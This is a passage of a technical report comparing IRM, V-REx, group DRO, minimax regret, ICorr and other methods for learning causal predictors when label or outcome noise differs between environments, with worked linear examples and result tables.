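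In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit of IRM in text classification. They inserted a token that matched the recorded class 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, then reversed the association at test time. With 20% label noise, pooled training reached 12%, 42% and 15% accuracy on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. IRM reached 67%, 80% and 73%, and its accuracy changed little as they increased the noise.

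Memorization can't explain much of that advantage, because Grunenwald and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear layer, with 768 weights per output, on at least 70,000 texts. They explain that IRM selects a noisy but invariant signal over a cleaner one that varies. But the signal is invariant only because both environments have the same noise rate. If 10% of labels were flipped in one environment and 30% in the other, it would no longer be invariant. They also note that IRM's original guarantees were developed mainly for regression.

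### Noise that differs between sites

Research on medical images treats unequal label noise as normal. Much of it concerns federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of patient data. Each hospital, called a client, is an environment in this report's sense. *FedGSCA* (2025) attributes differences in label quality to unequal resources and data collection, and warns that clients with noisy labels can harm a model that simply averages all clients' updates.

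*OCT-FedSIR* (2026) divides retinal images among simulated clients and corrupts the labels of only some clients. Its method identifies the unreliable clients and relabels their data with the help of the reliable ones. V-REx would set the opposite priority, since it penalizes the predictor for doing better where the labels are good.

In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026) used real annotation errors instead of simulated flips. The task is to outline organs, tumors and other structures, so the errors include misplaced contours and missed structures. They assembled six data sets and compared noise confined to some clients with noise spread over all of them. In a set of magnetic resonance scans from four centers, for example, two centers kept expert outlines and two received automatically generated ones.

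Their strongest method overall, FedSelect, gives more weight to informative samples and clients, though plain averaging remained competitive. The comparison included no penalty on differences in risk, and it was designed to measure how well methods match clean outlines, not whether they avoid features that mislead at a new hospital. It didn't test V-REx or IRM under unequal noise, though its data would suit such a test.

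Removing the wrong labels first is harder with several environments than with one. Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) point out in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that a correctly labeled image from an unusual domain can have the same high loss as a mislabeled one. A method that discards high-loss examples may therefore discard the variety needed to generalize. In a test with rotated digits, more than 20% of the examples that determined the boundary between classes lay in the region where mislabeled examples and those from unusual domains look alike.

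They propose comparing suspicious examples with examples from other domains, where misleading similarities such as a shared background are less likely. On the rotated digits, with 30% of labels switched between easily confused pairs, this raised the share of correct labels to 98%, compared with 76% for a baseline that compared examples within one domain. Accuracy in unseen domains rose from 87.9% to 97.8%. This relabeling could shrink a difference in flip rates before any penalty is applied, but the rotated digits don't test that, because their noise doesn't depend on the angle.

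Unequal label noise also matters for fairness, where the groups are people rather than data sources. Some definitions of fairness require a model to have the same risk in every group, and the REx paper notes that MM-REx with two environments corresponds to one such definition. Qiao and Low contrast their results with earlier work, which found that group-dependent label noise harms models trained with fairness methods. One way this can happen, as in the flip-rate example, is that one group's labels are wrong more often and the model equalizes the measured risks by becoming less informative about everyone.

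## Attempts to correct for differing noise levels

V-REx and MM-REx fail in environments A and B because the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in A and 4 in B. Each risk could be adjusted for the noise in its environment before the risks are compared. But the noise variance σ_Y,e² can't be observed directly, so each correction must use a proxy from the data, and the result depends heavily on which proxy it uses.

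### Subtracting the variance of the outcome

The simplest stand-in is the variance of Y itself. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tried it by comparing R_e − r_e instead of R_e, with the baseline r_e = Var(Y_e). If w is the weight of X1 in the equation for Y, the corrected risk of the causal predictor is

```
σ_Y,e² − (w²σ1,e² + σ_Y,e²) = −w²σ1,e²
```

The outcome noise cancels, leaving the negative of the variance that the causes explain. This quantity is the same in every environment only if the variance of the causes does not change between environments.

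This condition holds in A and B, and the baseline works there. The causal predictor's corrected risk is −1 in both, and the gap between the corrected risks of aX1 + bX2 is 3b(b − 2), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 2. The solution with b = 0 is the causal predictor. It has the lower total risk (5 against 13), so V-REx selects it in the limit of large β. At β = 10 the weight on X2 is already down to 0.06, compared with 0.78 without the baseline.

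In the paper's own experiments, however, the baseline failed. These are its errors on the linear tasks, where "causal" and "non-causal" again refer to the weights on X1 and X2. Scrambled tasks have only one meaningful error.

| Task | Outcome noise | Causal error | Non-causal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOU | equal | 0.82 | 1.42 |
| POU | equal | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| FOS (scrambled) | equal | 0.92 | – |
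| POS (scrambled) | equal | 0.94 | – |
| FEU | unequal | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| FES (scrambled) | unequal | 0.86 | – |

On tasks with equal noise, REx had errors below 0.01 without the baseline correction, and adding it made the results much worse. On FEU, the correction reduced the non-causal error from 19 but raised the causal error from 0.04 to 0.77.

The likely reason is that the noise in X1 follows the scale e in all of these tasks, so −w²σ1,e² varies 625-fold. The one-variable version with all coefficients equal to 1 shows what this does. In FOU, N1 and N2 have variance e² and N_Y has variance 1, so the corrected risk is

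```
e² · [(1 − a − b)² + b² − 1] + (1 − b)² − 1
```

This is the same at every e only if the bracket is zero. Under that condition, the anticausal predictor, (0, 1), has the lowest risk. Subtracting Var(Y_e) therefore causes the failure it was meant to fix, in a task where the outcome noise is equal across environments. In FEU, the same calculation leaves only two predictors, 0 and 2X1, and so excludes X1.

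Both calculations predict a causal error of 1, not far from the observed 0.82 and 0.77. The predicted non-causal errors, 1 in FOU and 0 in FEU, are further from the 1.42 and 1.04 observed in the experiments, which have ten variables per group and a finite penalty.

The baseline therefore suits a narrow class of problems. For example, if a study split each blood sample between two laboratories, the patients would be the same in both environments and only the precision of the reading would differ. This isn't guaranteed when the environments are two hospitals with different patients.

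The same assumption can enter a theoretical analysis unnoticed. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang and colleagues simplify V-REx by assuming that the model with zero coefficients has equal risk in all environments. Subtracting Var(Y_e) makes this true when the outcome is centered, because that model's corrected risk is then always zero. But the subtraction does not ensure that the causal predictor's corrected risks are equal.

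### Maximizing the worst explained variance

The REx paper took its baseline from Meinshausen and Bühlmann's work on maximin effects, which uses the same quantity, Var(Y_e) − R_e. For a centered outcome, this is the variance that a predictor explains in environment e. The maximin approach selects the predictor that maximizes the smallest explained variance across environments, without requiring the explained variances to be equal.

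Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) extend this from linear models to any machine learning method in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They call the explained variance a reward and assume access to labeled data from the sources and unlabeled inputs from the target environment. Their main theorem is that the best predictor is the weighted average of the sources' conditional means that is closest to zero over the target's inputs. This averaging preserves components that all sources share and tends to cancel those that vary around zero.

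The weights in this average don't depend on the sources' noise levels. With squared error in place of the reward, they do. For two sources, let D be the mean squared distance between their conditional means. The weight on source 1 is then

```
1/2 + (σ_1² − σ_2²)/(2D)        cut off at 0 and 1
```

where σ_1² and σ_2² are here the noise variances of the two sources. (The paper prints the formula without the factor 2 in the denominator, which its own quadratic program requires.) If source 1 is much noisier, squared error uses its model alone.

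This noise is what remains after using all the inputs. In A and B, X2 partly reveals N_Y, so changing the outcome noise also changes the conditional mean, and the weight on X2 rises from 1/2 in A to 4/5 in B. Maximizing the worst reward selects (1/2, 1/2), the best predictor for A, because every sensible predictor explains less variance there. Using squared error instead selects (1/5, 4/5), the best predictor for B. Both weights on X2 are positive, so averaging can't cancel them. After the flip, the reward-based predictor has a risk of 3.5, compared with 1 for the causal predictor and 5.5 for pooled training.

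### Regret and its benchmark

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the largest risk over the training environments. Because a risk is an average over the data distribution, this also minimizes the largest risk over all mixtures of those environments. Group DRO does not penalize differences in risk, but the noisiest environment can still dominate its objective.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the largest regret instead. They show the difference with an example that involves choosing between two estimates of a mean under squared loss. The first distribution always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability.

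| Estimate | Risk, first | Risk, second | Regret, first | Regret, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 because its largest risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for the other estimate. But the worst regret of 0.6 is 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the other estimate. Most of the second distribution's risk is a variance of 0.25 that no estimate can remove, so the largest risk doesn't reflect the large error that 0.6 makes on the first distribution. If any number could be chosen, group DRO would choose 0.5, the exact mean of the noisy distribution, while minimax regret would choose 0.3, halfway between the means.

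Regret fully corrects for unequal noise when no input depends on the noise. In the earlier example with X1 as the only input, where V-REx moved toward predicting zero or 2X1, the regrets are 4(1 − a)² and (1 − a)². They are equal only at a = 1, where both are zero, so minimizing or equalizing them gives the causal predictor. More generally, Freni and colleagues state that for squared error, if the model class contains each environment's conditional mean, a predictor's largest regret is its largest mean squared distance from those conditional means, which does not include the noise variance.

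They also show that if the inputs have the same distribution in every environment, the worst training regret bounds the regret in any new environment whose conditional mean is a weighted average of the training environments' conditional means. The same holds for the reward. Their result for plain squared error also requires the noise variance to be constant.

In A and B, X2 brings the noise back. Over all linear predictors, the lowest risks are 0.5 and 0.8, so the causal predictor has regrets of 0.5 and 3.2. For predictors with a = 1 − b, the regrets are

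```
in A:  2(b − 1/2)²
in B:  5(b − 4/5)²
```

The larger of the two regrets is smallest where they are equal, at b ≈ 0.68, with a regret of 0.07 in each environment. Group DRO gives b = 0.8. Minimax regret therefore keeps training from fully adopting the noisiest environment's model, but it leaves most of the weight on the spurious feature, and the risk after the flip is 5.2. More noise in B still raises that weight. If N_Y had variance 100 in B, minimax regret would give b = 0.93 and group DRO would give b = 0.99.

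Using regrets inside V-REx doesn't help, because the solution with equal regrets is the same predictor. In A and C, where only the noise in the effect differs, it does harm. V-REx with ordinary risks removes X2, while equal regrets leave a weight of 0.32 on it.

The trouble lies in the benchmark. The risks of 0.5 and 0.8 are attainable only with X2, so regret counts it against the causal predictor that it doesn't exploit the spurious feature. Agarwal and Zhang give an abstract case in which an unsuitable benchmark misleads regret, with three candidate predictors and two distributions:

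| Predictor | Risk, first | Risk, second |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| f3 | slightly above 0.5 | 0.4 |

Minimax regret selects f2, although f3 is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. This happens because regret on the first distribution is measured against f1, which has zero risk there but which nobody would use. Group DRO selects f3, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

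IRM compares each predictor with the best predictor that uses the same features. The causal predictor has zero regret against this benchmark in both A and B, so the benchmark corrects for their different noise levels. Agarwal and Zhang write IRM as minimizing the pooled risk subject to a limit ε on the worst regret, but their formula uses the best predictor in the whole class as the benchmark. Read literally, the formula would exclude the causal predictor for any ε below 3.2, because of its regret in B.

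Even with the right benchmark, ε has to be small. A single slope of 0.76 on X2 has a regret of only 0.03 in each environment relative to the best slope on X2, so a larger ε would let X2 pass.

### When regret does remove a proxy

Regret has worked better in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn a proxy goal because it usually coincides with the intended one. For example, a mouse that searches mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

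They compare maximizing average reward with minimizing maximum regret when training finds a policy within ε of the best. If the proxy and the intended goal diverge in at most a share ε of training mazes, a policy that always pursues the proxy can count as nearly optimal for average reward. They prove that this can't happen with minimax regret, because the policy stays within ε of optimal under any distribution over the same mazes. Maximizing worst-case reward without comparing it to the best achievable reward gives no such guarantee when some mazes allow only a low reward. Those mazes are the counterpart of noisy environments.

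The proof relies on an adversary that can move the cheese, so training includes situations where the proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward signal is reliable in those situations. A and B contain no such situation. If training used A and a flipped copy of A, with X2 = −Y + N2, minimax regret and group DRO would both select the causal predictor exactly. With B included as well, their weights on X2 would be 0.30 and 0.33, respectively. Adding an environment where the spurious relation breaks matters far more here than replacing risk with regret.

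### Testing moments instead of estimating a benchmark

Minimax regret requires the lowest attainable risk in each environment, and so a separately trained model for each. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid this step. Their stated target is the distance between a predictor h and the conditional mean of Y given all the inputs, in the environment where that distance is largest. The objective is

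```
minimize over h    max over e    max over q    E_e[2(Y − h(X)) q(X) − q(X)²]
```

The function q searches for a pattern in the errors. Write m_e(X) for the conditional mean. Since Y − m_e(X) averages zero at every value of X, it contributes nothing to the product with q(X), however large its variance. Completing the square turns the expression inside the maximum into

```
E_e[(m_e(X) − h(X))²] − E_e[(m_e(X) − h(X) − q(X))²]
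```

The best q makes the second term zero, which leaves the squared distance from the conditional mean. Hastings and colleagues prove that under squared loss their method is equivalent to minimax regret. Its advantage is computational, because they can simplify the search for q when using neural networks. In experiments on synthetic data and celebrity photographs, the method ran faster than minimax regret and performed comparably.

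It therefore gives X2 the same weight, 0.68, in both A and B. At the causal predictor, the best q is a multiple of X2 − X1, which detects N_Y. The objective there is 0.5 in A and 3.2 in B.

FAIR, the method of Gu and colleagues, has almost the same inner problem, but its opposing function takes only the predictor's own inputs, so the causal predictor has no penalty. This restriction is the moment-based counterpart of choosing the right benchmark for regret.

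### Comparing covariances with the outcome

Jin and colleagues compare a different quantity. Their method, ICorr (for invariant correlation), replaces the risks in the V-REx penalty with

```
ρ_e = E_e[(f(X) − E_e f(X)) · Y]
```

They call this a correlation, but it is a covariance, because they don't divide it by the standard deviations. They designed it for noisy inputs, which cause IRM to fail. An independent recording error M in X1 has no covariance with Y, so Cov(X1 + M, Y) equals Cov(X1, Y) however large M is.

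In a noisy version of Kamath and colleagues' two-input problem, V-REx with an infinitely strong penalty always predicts zero, as IRMv1 does, with a loss of 0.50. ICorr learns the shape predictor, whose loss stays at 0.18 when the relationship between color and the label reverses.

The next table adds V-REx, ICorr and a higher noise level to their Colored MNIST results. As before, one training environment has pixel noise and the test images are clean.

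| Noise in the second environment | Pooled | IRMv1 | V-REx | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 67.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |
| Variance 0.5 | 35.4% | 36.9% | 43.2% | 53.7% |
| Variance 1 | 35.6% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

ICorr has a clear advantage under noise, but its accuracy is modest. Guessing would give 50%, and individual ICorr runs at variance 0.5 ranged from 27% to 69%. The researchers recorded only runs whose test accuracy was below their training accuracy, a rule taken from the REx experiments. Every environment had 25% of its labels flipped, so the experiment doesn't test unequal outcome noise.

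The theory, however, covers more than its authors ask of it. They assume that the noise in Y has the same distribution everywhere, but the covariance they derive for the desired predictor is the variance of the part of Y that its causes explain, and the outcome noise doesn't appear in it. In the running example,

```
ρ_e = a + b + b·σ_Y,e²
```

The covariances in A and B differ by 3b, where b is the weight on X2. This difference is zero only at b = 0, so ICorr selects the causal predictor as the penalty strength λ goes to infinity. At finite λ, the weight is 10/(14 + 4.5λ), or about 0.02 at λ = 100. The penalty is convex because the covariance is linear in the coefficients, so training avoids the jump and the false minima of IRMv1.

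ICorr has the same weakness as the Var(Y_e) baseline. At the causal predictor, ρ_e = w²σ1,e², so the penalty is positive there whenever the variance of the causes changes. Suppose only N1 changes, from variance 1 to 4. Equal covariances then require a + b = 0, and the predictor with the lowest risk is (X2 − X1)/2. This predictor estimates only the noise N_Y and omits everything X1 contributes to Y. Its risk after the flip is 6.5. If N1 and N_Y both rise from 1 to 4, as in the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, ICorr selects the zero predictor.

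ICorr also fails in the case that V-REx handles. In A and C, the noise in X2 is independent of Y, so every predictor has the same covariance with Y in both environments. The penalty is therefore always zero, and ICorr returns the pooled predictor, with its weight of 0.29 on X2. ICorr can detect color on Colored MNIST only because color flips, unlike additive noise, change the covariance with the label.

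### Dividing by a noise level

Dividing each risk by σ_Y,e² would work in A and B if the noise variances were known. The causal predictor would have a scaled risk of 1 in both environments, and no other linear predictor would have equal scaled risks. But estimating σ_Y,e² from the data requires fitting a model of Y and taking its residual variance, which depends on the model's inputs.

| Inputs used to estimate the noise | Estimate in A | Estimate in B | Weight on X2 when scaled risks are equal |
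|---|---|---|---|
| None, i.e. Var(Y_e) | 2 | 5 | 0.50 |
| X1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| X2 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Only the second row gives the causal predictor, and choosing that row requires already knowing that X1 is the cause, so the correction is circular. Estimating the noise from the candidate predictor's own errors also fails, because it divides each risk by itself. The result is always 1, so every predictor meets the equal-risk condition.

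Outside information can sometimes provide the noise levels without a model of the outcome. The Malaysian laboratories, for example, measured their analysers' scatter on control material, without modelling the patients. If differences in instrument precision are the only reason that outcome noise differs, V-REx can subtract the measured variances from the risks. Such measurements don't help when the noise differs because of an unmeasured cause of Y.

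Subtracting the noise variance is safer than dividing by it when the estimate is imperfect. If the estimate for B is 3.6 instead of the true 4, equalizing the risks after subtraction puts a weight of 0.07 on X2, while equalizing them after division puts a weight of 0.28 on it. A small error has a larger effect with division because the corrected gap changes quadratically in b near the causal predictor, whereas with subtraction it changes linearly.

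Agarwal and Zhang also have a version that rescales regrets by factors estimated from the data. Its benchmark is still the best predictor in the whole class, so the objection from A and B still applies.

### Comparing errors within each environment

Some recent methods build on REx or IRM without addressing unequal outcome noise. Yoshida and Slavakis extrapolate IRM's gradient penalty. In one linear test, their method reduced the average error in the causal weights from 0.49 to 0.22, though the spreads were larger than the averages. The noise in Y had variance 1 in every environment, so the test doesn't show how the method behaves when the variance differs between environments.

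*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a correction that starts from a single data set and so avoids comparing noise levels between environments. If the noise in Y is independent of the causal prediction, the causal predictor's mean squared error is the same whether it predicts a high or a low value, while another predictor's error may vary with its prediction.

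Their penalty measures this variation. For each threshold, it compares the mean squared error of the group of examples with predictions below the threshold to the overall mean squared error. It multiplies the difference by the group's share of the examples, squares the result, and averages over thresholds. Each group is in effect a synthetic environment. With several real environments, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each, so the causal predictor can have an error of 1 throughout A and 4 throughout B without any penalty.

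The anticausal predictor fails this test in the running example. When X2 = t, its mean squared error is

```
in A:  2/3 + t²/9
in B:  5/6 + t²/36
```

Both average 1, which is why V-REx accepts the predictor, but within each environment the error grows for extreme predictions.

For normally distributed data and linear predictors, the mean squared error is constant across predicted values exactly when the best-fitting slope of Y on the prediction is 1. This condition is equivalent to a zero gradient in IRMv1, so the earlier results for IRMv1 apply here too. Only the causal predictor and a constant prediction satisfy it in both environments A and B. In A alone, an ellipse of coefficients satisfies it, so Yang and colleagues need a further orthogonality condition to identify the causal predictor from one distribution.

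The method still assumes equal noise within each environment, so the variance of Y must not depend on the predicted value. Food spending, the textbook example of heteroskedasticity, would violate this assumption even if every country had identical data.

For several environments, Yang and colleagues combine their penalty with an earlier method, DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). DRIG minimizes the risk in a reference environment plus γ times the average excess risk across environments. With A as the reference and equal weights, this is equivalent to training on data where N_Y has variance 1 + 1.5γ, so a larger γ moves the predictor toward X2. DRIG's guarantee covers larger shifts of the kinds seen in training, including noisier outcomes, but DRIG isn't designed to recover the causal predictor. The two parts of the combined method therefore move the predictor in opposite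 directions in A and B. On gene-perturbation data from human cells, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, which is evidence that it predicts robustly but not that it recovers the causal predictor.

### The corrections side by side

The table gives the coefficients (a, b) that each method selects with unlimited data and, for methods with a penalty, in the limit of a strong penalty. The causal predictor is (1, 0). In the last column, the variances of N1 and N_Y both rise from 1 to 4.

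| Method | What must be constant for the causal predictor to pass | Only outcome noise differs (A and B) | Only the effect's noise differs (A and C) | Cause and outcome noise both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, uncorrected | Outcome noise across environments | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| V-REx minus Var(Y_e) | Variance explained by the causes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) or (2, 0) |
| V-REx minus known noise | Nothing further, if the noise is known exactly | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
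| Group DRO | No such test | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| Worst-case reward | No such test | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| Minimax regret over all linear predictors, or moments | No such test | (0.32, 0.68) | (0.68, 0.32) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| Regret over the same features (IRM) | Mean of Y given the causes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| ICorr | Variance explained by the causes | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.29) | (0, 0) |
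| Constant error within each environment | Noise across predicted values | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
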